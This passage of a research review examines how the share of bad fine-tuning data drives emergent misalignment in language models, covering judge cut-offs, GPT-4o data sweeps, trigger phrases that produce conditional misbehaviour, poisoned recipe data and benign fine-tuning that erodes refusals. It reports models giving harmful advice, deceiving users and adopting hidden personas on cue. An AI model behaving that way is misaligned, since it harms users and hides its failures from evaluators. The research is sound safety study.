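Safety data can be ambiguous in the same way. If every harmful request in the training data contains alarming words and no harmless request does, the shortcut of refusing at alarming words fits the data as well as the intended rule does. The grammar experiment also showed that data from a different task can determine which rule a model learns, since the copied statements contained no questions. A developer who changed the share of an apparently unrelated source might therefore change which safety rule the model learns, although nobody has shown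 this for refusals in an experiment of this kind.

### The judge's cut-off in misalignment scores

Emergent misalignment has its own scoring rule, which usually counts an answer as misaligned if the judge gives it an alignment score below 30 out of 100. With a cut-off like this, a gradual decline in alignment scores can look like a sudden rise in misalignment, and the data share at which the rise seems to happen depends on the cut-off. The following made-up example assumes that the scores at each data share follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

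| Share of bad data | Average alignment score | Rate with a cut-off of 30 | Rate with a cut-off of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 0.1% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 50 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 40 | 16% | 84% |
| 0.4 | 30 | 50% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 84% | 99.9% |

With a cut-off of 30, misalignment seems to rise sharply between shares of 0.3 and 0.5. With a cut-off of 50, most of the rise is over by 0.3. Comparing more cut-offs could help show whether the answers changed abruptly, and would require only the original scores. If the answers changed abruptly at one share, the misalignment rate should jump there under every cut-off that the scores cross. If the steepest part of the curve moves with the cut-off, the scores were probably changing gradually.

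Real scores cluster at some values more than they would in a bell curve. *Position* applied different rules to the same sets of answers and found that the results depended heavily on whether a score of exactly 30 counted as misaligned.

| Fine-tuning data | Judge | Rate if 30 counts | Rate if 30 does not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal dataset | GPT-4o mini | 42.00% | 26.87% |
| Unusual aesthetic preferences | GPT-4o mini | 9.62% | 3.72% |
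| Unusual aesthetic preferences | GPT-5 mini | 12.87% | 8.02% |
| Scatological preferences | GPT-4o mini | 6.78% | 3.15% |
| Scatological preferences | GPT-5 mini | 7.18% | 5.18% |

For the legal dataset, 15% of the answers scored exactly 30. *Position* removed the problem at the boundary by replacing the judge's single score with an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. The rate for the legal dataset was then 32.71% under either rule. Separately, changing the judge more than doubled one of the rates.

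Another set of results suggests the cause. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, took models with emergent misalignment and trained them further to give similar outputs across samples or versions of a prompt. They recalculated the misalignment rates from 509,453 scored answers, using cut-offs of 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40. The results were the same at 25 as at 30, and the same at 35 as at 40, so the judge must have given almost no scores between the multiples of ten. A small drop in an answer's quality can therefore leave its score unchanged or lower it by ten points.

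A second cut-off, on the rate itself, would magnify the problem. If a developer called a model dangerous whenever more than 5% of its answers were misaligned, the same answers from the model with unusual aesthetic preferences would make it dangerous at 9.62% and acceptable at 3.72%. If a sweep reported only these labels, even a rate that changed steadily would appear to jump where it crossed 5%.

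Comparisons between models depend much less on the cut-off than the rates themselves do. In Africa and Mani's check, the extra training lowered misalignment in at least 96% of the 75 runs at every cut-off. The average reduction varied more, from 1.6 percentage points with a cut-off of 20 to 6.7 points with a cut-off of 40. Much of the improvement therefore came from answers that were only moderately bad, and a developer who cared mainly about the worst answers would have gained less.

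Two other checks gave similar results. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned models on advice that is sound in one setting and harmful in another. For instance, after learning to recommend keeping research data, the models more often recommended keeping the private data of app users. Their judge scores misalignment, so a higher score is worse, and the usual cut-off is 70. When they tried cut-offs from 50 to 90, the rates changed but the pattern before and after fine-tuning did not. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, ranked eight models by how much misalignment they developed after fine-tuning. Across 15 combinations of cut-offs for alignment and coherence, the rank correlation with the usual ranking was never below 0.976. If there were no ties, at most one pair of neighbouring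 models swapped places in each ranking.

These checks make it unlikely that emergent misalignment is just an effect of the cut-off. They are weaker evidence about abruptness, because they compared models before and after training or with each other, and none varied the share of bad data. A ranking can stay the same under every cut-off while the shape of a curve changes completely. In the made-up example, the rate rises with the share under both cut-offs, but at different places.

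Excluding incoherent answers from the total can also distort a curve. If 10 of 100 answers are misaligned and 40 of the others become incoherent, the misalignment rate rises from 10% to 17% with no new misaligned answers. Domingues and colleagues found that fine-tuning lowered the proportion of coherent answers from Qwen3-8B by 26.5 percentage points on average. Researchers also differ in how strictly they judge coherence. Dubiński and colleagues normally require a coherence score above 50, but in one variant of their test they raised the cut-off to 99 to keep only clearly coherent answers.

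A flat misalignment rate can also be misleading. In the tests by Domingues and colleagues, models fine-tuned on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0% on the eight questions that most studies use. Yet on a separate set of questions about social groups, their rate of stereotyped answers rose 18% of the way to the maximum. A sweep that used only the eight questions could miss such a change, whether gradual or sudden. Domingues and colleagues trained 104 fine-tuned models, but only one for each combination of model and dataset, so their results cannot show whether other seeds would have put a model in a different cluster.

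## GPT-4o fine-tuned on mixes of good and bad advice

Two groups have measured how misalignment in GPT-4o changes with the share of bad data. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to know how much of a dataset a developer must check to avoid emergent misalignment, so they fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad answers. They mixed secure with insecure code in one series of experiments, and correct with subtly incorrect health advice in the other. The errors in the incorrect advice were hidden among plausible technical details.

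### Where the two curves rise

Wang and colleagues tested each model on their 44 prompts with the strict judge described earlier.

| Share of bad answers | Misalignment, health advice | Misalignment, code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.8% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 18.2% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 30.5% | 0.7% |
| 0.90 | 49.0% | 1.5% |
| between 0.90 and 1 | 57.0% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 61.5% | 17.7% |

At lower shares, neither kind of data produced measurable misalignment. Wang and colleagues don't regard 0.25 as a safe limit, because earlier data-poisoning studies had changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares.

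The health results rule out a single jump from no misalignment to the final level. If the rate never falls as the share rises, a jump between two tested shares cannot exceed the difference between their rates, which is at most 18.5 percentage points (between 0.75 and 0.90). The rate rises by about half a point for each 0.01 of share up to 0.75 and by about 1.2 points after that, so the curve steepens with no obvious break. Smaller jumps could still lie between the tested shares.

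The code results are harder to interpret because almost the whole rise in misalignment happens above an insecure share of 0.90. Replacing 600 of the 6,000 insecure examples with secure ones removed more than nine tenths of the misalignment. The only result between shares of 0.90 and 1.00, a rate of 10.9%, suggests a steep ramp, but a jump of 9.4 points, over half the total rise, is still possible. The results could also be bimodal, since there is only one rate per share.

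In both sweeps, good data had more effect than its share would suggest. In the earlier example of two contradictory sources, the model's probability of complying rose in exact proportion to the share. For health advice at a bad-data share of 0.50, the same rule would predict a misalignment rate of 31%, but the measured rate was 18%. For code at 0.90, it would predict 16%, but the measured rate was 1.5%. The judge's cut-off may account for part of this gap by hiding an early decline. The models had begun to change by a share of 0.05, where an internal feature linked to toxic characters was already more active.

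The test may also make health advice look worse at low shares. Ten of the 44 prompts are health questions, so harmful answers to them resemble the fine-tuning data. A model that answered a quarter of these harmfully and all the others well would score 5.7%, almost exactly the rate at a share of 0.25. This can't explain the rates at higher shares, because ten prompts can contribute at most 23 percentage points. Models fine-tuned on bad advice about mathematics or car maintenance also became about as misaligned as those fine-tuned on bad health advice. Wang and colleagues say the rates for code are lower because they produced that data differently and because the models often replied with code, which the judge does not count as misaligned.

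### A second sweep and its conflicting conclusions

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* reports sweeps with the same model and number of examples. They cover code, finance, health and law, with five shares of incorrect answers from 10% to 90% and three seeds for each setting. Finance, health and law have separate runs for obvious and subtle errors. A judge rated answers to general questions from 1 (good) to 5 (evil), and the rates below are the percentages of evil answers.

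| Fine-tuning data | Shares of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50 | Share of 0.75 | Share of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, obvious errors | 0% | 9.5% | 22.5% |
| Finance, subtle errors | 0% | 5.0% | 38.9% |
| Law, obvious errors | 0% | 2.3% | 29.7% |
| Law, subtle errors | 0% | 0% | 46.5% |
| Code, obvious errors | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Health is missing here because the published table for it repeats the finance figures exactly.

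The paper concludes that even 10% incorrect data causes "a dramatic drop in both technical performance and safety", but its results section describes alignment as resilient, with noticeable effects only once about three quarters of the data is incorrect. The figures support the results section, since no model fine-tuned on data that was half incorrect or less gave any answer that the judge rated evil.

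The claim about technical performance has more support, but bad data may not have caused the drop. The judge rated 89% of the original GPT-4o's answers to finance questions as excellent, but only 16% after fine-tuning on data with 10% obvious errors. The figure was similar with 25% errors (14%) and 50% errors (17%), so it hardly depended on the share of errors. The study's data point for zero errors is the original GPT-4o, without fine-tuning. The drop between 0% and 10% therefore combines the effects of fine-tuning and bad answers, and could look like a jump caused by the first bad examples. Testing a model fine-tuned only on correct answers would separate the two effects. For code, safety and basic quality did not drop in this way. With 10% errors, 3% of answers were poor or dangerous, compared with 4% for the original model.

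The result for subtle legal errors is the best candidate for a jump in either study. The rate rose from 0% to 46.5% between shares of 0.75 and 0.90, an average of just over 3 points for each 0.01 of share. The paper tested no shares in between, so the rise could have been gradual or sudden. It also reports one figure per setting rather than one per seed, so the three models at each setting may have differed widely.

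The zeros in the table are less certain than they look. A rate of 2.3% corresponds to one answer in 44. If each setting had only about 44 answers, a result of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, so a rise like the one Wang and colleagues found for health advice at a share of 0.25 could go undetected.

In both studies, insecure code caused little misalignment until it made up nearly all of the data. Their results differ at a bad-advice share of 0.50, where one found a misalignment rate of 18.2% for health advice and the other found zero for finance and law. Different topics, judges and test questions could all contribute to this gap. Domingues and colleagues warn that a misalignment rate depends on the dataset, the model and the training setup, and that two models with the same rate may be misaligned in entirely different ways. Developers therefore cannot use these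 studies to conclude that a share of 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75 is safe for other data.

### Bad examples with unequal effects

Some bad examples contribute more to misalignment than others, and a sweep over the share of bad examples does not measure this difference. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) at the research group EleutherAI fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice. They then estimated how much each example contributed to misalignment, using an approximation to the influence function described earlier. To check the estimates, they removed selected examples and trained again, with 12 runs for each selection.

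Paulo and colleagues trained only on bad examples. With the full dataset, the misalignment rate was about 45%. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed it, but removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. When they trained on just 5% of the examples, the rate was 60% with one selection and 20% with another. Two datasets with the same size and the same share of bad data can therefore produce misalignment rates that differ threefold.

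The number of examples does not reliably predict misalignment either. A random 5% of the career advice, about 300 examples, caused slightly more misalignment than the full dataset, whereas 500 examples of insecure code had caused little.

Another of their experiments started from equal amounts of good and bad advice and removed a fifth of the data in one of two ways. Using a safety classifier removed only bad answers, which lowered the share of bad data from 0.50 to 0.375. Using the influence estimates lowered it to about 0.385, because about 4% of the answers removed were good ones selected by mistake. Yet the models trained on this second dataset were slightly less misaligned, even though it had a larger share of bad data.

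Developers could only partly predict an example's influence by reading it. The most influential answers were more often overconfident and plainly wrong, such as telling someone in digital marketing to avoid all courses and post on social media at random. One of the least influential recommended a beginners' course to an experienced engineer. The rankings also differed between models. For car advice, the correlation between two models' rankings was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, and for career and educational advice it was sometimes negative. Two seeds of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. No single set of corrected weights would therefore turn the share into a measure that works for every model.

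Random selection averages out much of this variation, since even 5% of a 6,000-example dataset is 300 bad examples. Published sweeps that choose bad examples at random can still give a meaningful curve for one dataset. But in practice developers remove bad data with filters, which catch some kinds of error more often than others, so the effect of halving the share of bad data depends on which bad examples remain.

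Answer length is a further complication. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that a misaligned model seemed to recover immediately when trained on good financial advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the good answers to the length of the bad ones, the immediate recovery largely disappeared. In a mixture, such a difference in length would also make the share of bad answers differ from their share of the answer tokens. If good answers are three times as long as bad ones, a dataset with equal numbers of each takes only a quarter of its answer tokens from the bad ones.

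### Spreading bad data over topics and tasks

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports some evidence that a fixed amount of bad data does more harm when it is spread thinly over many topics. The experiment used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and 230,447 tokens of bad data. It measured how much fine-tuning raised the log-probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

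Fine-tuning on bad data from four domains raised the log-probability by 128.2. Fine-tuning a separate model on each domain's part of that data, then adding together the four weight changes, raised it by 115.6. Fine-tuning on an equally varied mix of harmless data raised it by 115.2. Training on the four bad domains together therefore added about 13 units, or roughly a tenth of the total.

Other measurements support this result less strongly. On a fuller measure that also accounts for how likely the model is to give a good answer, the four-domain model scored 9.2 units below the combined single-domain models but 6.3 above the harmless mix. A judge rated 26.9% of the four-domain model's answers as misaligned, compared with an average of 15.4% for single domains, but chance could explain the difference. A mix of only code and finance reached 41.0%, so the choice of domains may matter more than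 their number.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned models on bad answers from three topics (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same topic. For example, a model fine-tuned on bad medical tutoring tended to be more misaligned when tutoring in finance than when summarising medical texts. This could also help explain the gap between health advice and code in the OpenAI experiment, since many of that experiment's test prompts ask for advice and none of the code examples give any.

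Askin and colleagues also varied the mix of training data directly, in a small model trained from scratch on artificial sequences. Each task had two valid kinds of answer, which they called aligned and misaligned, although neither was harmful. They pre-trained the model on a mix of both, trained it to give the aligned answers, then fine-tuned it on misaligned answers in one topic and measured how far the misaligned answers spread to other topics.

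For the easiest task, the increase in misaligned answers stayed between 15 and 18 percentage points whether the misaligned kind made up 32.5% or 100% of the pre-training data. For the hardest task, the increase roughly doubled over the same range, from about 7 points to 15. In a related experiment, misalignment spread less widely from tasks the model had learned poorly. Askin and colleagues suggest that the model handles such a task separately in each topic, so a change in one topic has less effect on the others.

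### Sudden changes during training

Some descriptions of emergent misalignment as a phase transition refer to a change during a single training run, not to the effect of changing the share of bad data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner and colleagues fine-tuned a model with a minimal adapter, a small set of added weights. According to Rao and colleagues, Turner's team found a sharp transition between an aligned and a misaligned regime.

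One sign of the transition was a turn in the path of the adapter's weights. The test for a turn subtracts the weights at a given step from those five steps earlier and from those five steps later. The two differences point in opposite directions if the path is straight, and in the same direction if it doubles back.

Rao and colleagues tried to reproduce this with risky financial advice. They saw a sudden turn near step 200 of the first round of fine-tuning, but it did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers and did not appear in later rounds. They did reproduce the misalignment, so their results cast doubt on the turn as a signal but not on the change in behaviour.

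*Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch, 2025) breaks the change in a model's behaviour into parts using order parameters, which physicists use to distinguish one phase from another. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), Arnold and Lörch found that alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change and got worse last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked.

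Schreiber and Goldstein saw a similar order in their own runs on insecure code. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, a 671-billion-parameter model, alignment stayed close to that of a control model until step 8 of 40 and then fell sharply. By step 8 the model had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task. The timing varied between seeds. Qwen3-235B's last safe checkpoint was at step 24 with one seed and at step 12 with another.

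Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model becomes misaligned over 20 steps once it has seen a certain number of bad examples. With only bad data this happens at step 200, so at a bad-data share of $s$ it happens at step $200/s$. If every run lasts 1,500 steps, a model trained at a share of 0.25 makes the transition at step 800, and models trained at higher shares make it earlier. A sweep from 0.25 to 1 therefore compares models that have all made the transition. Their final misalignment can still vary smoothly with the share, even though each model changed suddenly during training. The health results could fit this pattern.

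At a share of 0.133, by contrast, the transition would come right at the end of the run. About 11 more bad examples out of 6,000 would then be enough to move the final model across the transition, and the sweep would seem to show a jump. With runs of 3,000 steps, that apparent jump would move to a share of 0.067, whereas a true threshold in the share would stay where it was, as the biography threshold appeared to in longer runs. Repeating a sweep with longer runs can therefore distinguish a slow transition from a true threshold.

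The amount of training can also change the outcome, even when the share of bad data is fixed. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code with a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.03 times the usual value. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and preserved 97.7% of the performance on the coding task. Misalignment could therefore rise at different shares of bad data in two sweeps that use different learning rates.

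A switch between minima of the training loss could make the share of misaligned answers jump only if one minimum were aligned and another misaligned. Zhang and colleagues looked for other minima by repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate during fine-tuning, which can push a model from one minimum to another. They found no run that was much better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. They acknowledge that the runs may never have reached a different minimum, and they did not vary the share of bad data.

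## Insecure code diluted with ordinary chat data

Insecure code in a real training set is more likely to be mixed with ordinary conversations than with matching examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and the later GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat data, varying the share of insecure code from 0 to 1. The chat data paired everyday requests from a public Anthropic dataset with answers from GPT-4.1. They trained at least three models with different seeds on each mixture.

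### One set of models, two different curves

The researchers asked each model the usual eight questions, first on their own and then with a standing instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, which is how programmers write text in code. The instruction is harmless, but it resembles the insecure-code examples.

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, question only | GPT-4o, code cue | GPT-4.1, question only | GPT-4.1, code cue |
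|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 0.90 | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| 1 | 20% | 65% | – | – |

The figures for a share of 1 come from the original insecure-code experiment, which Dubiński and colleagues cite for comparison. The code cue in that experiment may have been worded differently, so the 65% is only roughly comparable with the other figures.

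With the question alone, GPT-4o looks safe at every share of insecure code up to 0.90, and at least about 98% of the total rise in misalignment occurs between 0.90 and 1. Wang and colleagues, who diluted insecure code with secure code, had likewise found a misalignment rate of only 0.7% at a share of 0.75. Evans reports that emergent misalignment is stronger in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o. If GPT-4.1 also reaches a rate of at least 20% at a share of 1, at least roughly 90% of its rise also occurs between 0.90 and 1.

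With the code cue, GPT-4o's misalignment rate rises from 0% without fine-tuning to about 22% by the time the share of insecure code reaches 0.20. It then rises by less than 3 percentage points between 0.20 and 0.90. GPT-4.1's rate increases more gradually, rising 12 points over the same range. Misalignment therefore appears to begin below a share of 0.20 when the questions include the cue, but only above 0.90 when they don't.

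Neither curve proves that there is a true jump. Models trained with a share of only 0.05 gave some misaligned answers with the cue, so the early rise could be steep but continuous, starting near zero.

Dubiński and colleagues define conditional misalignment as emergent misalignment that appears only when the prompt resembles the bad training data. With the cue, the models gave harmful advice, endorsed extreme views and deceived users on subjects unrelated to code. Other cues also worked, including a web-application template and, more weakly, a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. The team found the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1 with both insecure code and bad advice about computer security. For the security advice, the cue was a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner.

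### Questions on which more bad data did less harm

On some individual questions, misalignment with the code cue either peaked at a middle share of insecure code and then declined, or appeared suddenly beyond some share. For example, on a question that offers to fulfil the model's one wish, GPT-4o's misalignment rate fell over part of the range as the share of insecure code rose.

To check whether this was noise, Dubiński and colleagues trained six models instead of three at shares of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.90. The 95% confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap. This is good evidence, but it is weakened because they could look for a gap on any of the eight questions. Two such intervals around the same true rate fail to overlap about 0.6% of the time. Eight questions and three shares give 24 pairs to compare, so the chance of at least one false gap could be as high as 13%. Intervals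 based on only six models also tend to be too narrow.

The sudden appearances rest on averages over three or six models at a few shares, so they need not be true jumps.

These movements are hard to see in the average over all eight questions because they partly cancel. GPT-4o's average rose by 2.7 points as the share of bad data rose from 0.20 to 0.90. The same increase would result if one question fell by 40 points and the other seven each rose by about 9. A developer who halved the share of bad data could therefore see a better average while one kind of bad answer became more common.

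Dubiński and colleagues do not explain the peaks. They may arise because models trained mostly on code reply with code more often, and judges usually leave such replies out or don't count them as misaligned. The decline at high shares of code would then be weak evidence about how safe the model is. Publishing the proportion of code replies for each question and share would settle this.

Separate scores for different kinds of misbehaviour would help with the averaging problem. The benchmark by Domingues and colleagues scores eight kinds separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), with about 400 test items for each. But it leaves out items from the same subject area as the fine-tuning data, so that models don't score as broadly misaligned just for doing what they were trained to do. For a model trained on insecure code, this rule excludes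 requests for malware, for example, and it could also exclude some of the prompts most likely to reveal conditional misalignment.

### Poisonous fish recipes

Code looks very different from chat, which may make it easy for a model to keep the two separate. In a second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues used recipes for both the good and the bad examples. Every fish or seafood recipe contained a poisonous ingredient, and no other recipe did. One recipe for baked cod, for example, called for crushed oleander leaves. The poisonous recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data.

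The team then asked the eight questions in ordinary and maritime versions. At a share of 0.20, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% to one who wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 1.4% to one planning a seafood dinner party with historical figures. The ordinary versions of these three questions produced no misaligned answers. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

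Misalignment on the maritime questions rose with the share of harmful recipes. Dubiński and colleagues write in their main text that the rate on ordinary questions was zero for every mixture, but their appendix reports misaligned answers from GPT-4.1 to several ordinary questions even at a share of 0.10, and more at higher shares. In this newer model, misalignment was therefore not completely limited to questions with the cue.

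In this design, every fish recipe is poisonous. If some had been safe, fish would have been a less reliable cue for poison, and the bad behaviour might have spread further or weakened. Varying the proportion of fish recipes that are poisonous, while holding the total share of poisonous recipes constant, could separate the effect of the cue from the effect of the share.

### Trigger phrases with little or no harmless data

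Models can learn such a condition without good examples to compare with the bad ones. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) trained three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters only on harmful medical advice. Every training request ended with a trigger, which was an instruction to put the answer between two tags. The models then gave misaligned answers to 12.2–22.8% of questions that included the trigger and to at most 1.0% of those that did not. When the training data contained no trigger, the rate on ordinary questions was 9.5–23.5%.

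Saxena then added harmless medical examples without the trigger to the data for one of the models, Qwen 2.5 14B.

| Part of the harmless set added | Approximate share of harmful data | Misaligned without trigger | Misaligned with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| 10% | 0.97 | 0.2% | 21.5% |
| 20% | 0.94 | 0.2% | 20.8% |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.5% | 19.2% |
| all | 0.75 | 0.5% | 18.5% |

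Saxena concludes that the amount of harmless data hardly matters, but the figures in the last column are compatible with both no effect and simple dilution. The experiment covered only a narrow range of mixtures. The percentages appear to refer to a harmless set of 423 examples, against 1,247 harmful ones, so even the full set would leave about three quarters of the data harmful. If misalignment with the trigger fell in exact proportion to the harmful share, it would be 17.0% in the last row, close to the measured 18.5%. With 400 answers per rate, the whole decline could also be due to chance.

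The column without the trigger is more informative. The rate there was zero even with no harmless data in the training mixture, so leaving out the trigger was enough to keep it at zero without any dilution.

That was not true for every subject. Models trained only on risky financial advice with the trigger still gave misaligned answers to 6.25–16.25% of questions without the trigger. Adding 20% harmless data lowered this from 16.25% to 2.5% for Qwen and from 13.75% to 6.25% for Llama 3.1 8B. Saxena suggests that bad financial advice is harder to isolate because financial ideas such as risk and return appear throughout much of a model's general knowledge. The rates are all multiples of 1.25%, which is consistent with 80 answers per rate, so the smaller differences could be noise.

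The trigger did not have to match the training wording exactly. Two rewordings of the tag instruction produced misalignment rates of 11.2% and 10.0%, compared with 21.8% for the original. In another run, every harmful answer in the training data began with "it looks like a duck". Asking the model to begin with "it quacks like a duck" instead produced a misalignment rate of 23.8%, compared with 17.5% for the training phrase.

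### Learning when to behave badly

Dubiński and colleagues propose that fine-tuning on bad data shifts a model's behaviour in general and also teaches it to behave badly in contexts that resemble the bad data. Harmless examples work against the general shift, because a model that behaves badly everywhere predicts them poorly. They do little against the context-specific behaviour, because they rarely contain similar contexts.

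The earlier example of two contradictory sources can illustrate this. When both sources contained the same request, the model's probability of complying was equal to the share $s$. Suppose instead that bad examples always carry a cue and good ones never do. The model can then have one probability of behaving badly with the cue, $p_c$, and another without it, $p_0$. Its training loss is

$$-s\log p_c - (1-s)\log(1-p_0).$$

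For every share strictly between 0 and 1, the loss is lowest at $p_c = 1$ and $p_0 = 0$, so the share has no effect on the best model. At a share of exactly 1, the second term disappears and the data no longer constrain $p_0$. Such a model would behave well on plain questions as long as the data contained any good examples, and might behave badly once there were none. This resembles GPT-4o's results on plain questions. Real models train for a limited time and on imperfect cues, which would make the change gradual.

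In the GPT-4o results, misalignment did not fall in proportion to the share of insecure code. Scaling down the rates measured at a share of 1 gives an expected rate of 18% on plain questions at a share of 0.90, but the measured rate was below 0.4%. With the cue, the expected rate at a share of 0.20 is 13%, but the measured rate was 22.3%.

Alternatively, the cue may push every model towards bad answers by the same amount, while harmless data reduce a single underlying tendency to give them. If so, the cue's effect on the log-odds of a bad answer should be about the same at every share. For GPT-4o trained only on insecure code, the cue raises the rate of bad answers from 20% to 65%, an increase of 2.0 in the log-odds. At a share of 0.90, it raises the rate from below 0.4% to 25.0%, an increase of at least 4.4. The cue therefore appears to matter much more once harmless data are present, as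 one would expect if those data teach the model where not to misbehave. This comparison relies on averages over questions and on the figures from the original experiment, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't prove it.

Cues cannot be the whole explanation. In the OpenAI sweep, the harmless examples were code, like the insecure ones, yet replacing a tenth of the data with secure code removed most of the misalignment. Harmless examples can evidently suppress the general shift even when no obvious cue separates them from the insecure ones. Wang and colleagues did not repeat their questions with a code cue, a test that would show whether their models were also conditionally misaligned.

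Bakman and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on about 1,000 examples of advice about research data. The models then applied that advice to private data, giving misaligned answers to 11.9–31.2% of the privacy questions. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably lower these rates, and adding more sometimes raised them. Adding acceptable answers about private data lowered them substantially. This suggests that the topic of the good examples can matter more than their number, although the study did not test the dilution of bad data, because the original training examples were harmless in their own context.

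The mechanism also changes how we should interpret the original control experiment, in which the training examples openly requested insecure code for reasons such as teaching, and the models seemed aligned. When Dubiński and colleagues put the questions inside a similar classroom request, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. Models trained on insecure code and then on harmless chat can also retain conditional misalignment, as a later section describes.

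Developers who know which data are bad can test a model with prompts that resemble them, but they would usually have removed such data already. Others have to guess the cue, which can be an unlikely one. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, among 3,000 harmless examples, with a standing instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without that instruction, most of the models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler. Several gave it much more often when told never to adopt any unexpected characters.

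## Refusals weakened by fine-tuning and preserved by a small share of safety data

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the data contain nothing like the insecure code or bad advice in the earlier experiments. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, took two models that refused most harmful requests and fine-tuned them on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular sets of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. They sent each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the replies for harm from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of replies with the worst rating.

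| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Openly harmful examples weakened refusals far more. Larger training steps and smaller batches of examples also generally weakened them more.

Later work found the same effect with narrower data. According to *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning on school maths problems makes models substantially less safe, though less than harmful data does. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 138 fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters. In models that had stopped refusing, the internal activity still showed whether a request was harmful. Harmless fine-tuning therefore seems to break the link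 between this information and refusal rather than erase the information.

As with bad advice, some harmless examples do more damage than others. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on three different selections of 3,000 examples from Dolly's 15,000. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 2.1% before fine-tuning to 5.8% with examples that pushed moderately on the model's weights, 12.7% with a random selection, and 18.4% with the examples that pushed hardest. Many of the hardest-pushing examples called for very short answers, whereas the model usually gives long ones. Bach and colleagues suggest that such examples pull the model back towards its pre-training behaviour, which the next section discusses.

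### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, measured how far a model's weights can move before it stops refusing. They picked a random direction, scaled it to the size of the weights in each layer, and moved the weights along it in small steps. At each step they sent the model 80 harmful requests and searched the replies for typical refusal phrases. In all four open models they tested, refusals stayed at their original level up to a certain distance and then collapsed almost all at once. Peng and colleagues call the region where refusals hold a safety basin. Accuracy on exam questions instead peaked at the original weights and declined gradually on either side.

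Part of the sharpness may arise because Peng and colleagues always took the most likely next token, which can make a reply flip while its probability changes smoothly. If all 80 requests are plainly harmful and have similar log-odds of refusal, the replies would flip at about the same distance. Exam questions probably vary more in how close the model is to a wrong answer, which would spread out the flips. Plotting the log-odds of refusal against distance would test this explanation.

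A cliff in weight space does not have to produce one in the share. Let $S(x)$ be the refusal rate of a model with weights $x$, and let $x(s)$ be the weights that training reaches at share $s$. As long as both are smooth,

$$\frac{dS}{ds} = \nabla S \cdot \frac{dx}{ds}.$$

At the edge of the basin $\nabla S$ is large, so even a modest movement of the weights can change refusals a lot. Suppose the edge is 0.1 units wide. If the weights move 2 units per unit of share as they cross it, refusals collapse over a 0.05 change in share. If they move 20 units per unit of share, refusals collapse over a 0.005 change, which would look like a jump in most sweeps. If the weights move along the edge or stay well inside the basin, refusals hardly change. A true jump would still require the weights themselves to jump, as they do at a fold. Close to the edge, however, the random seed could determine which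 side a run ends on, so the results at one share could be bimodal.

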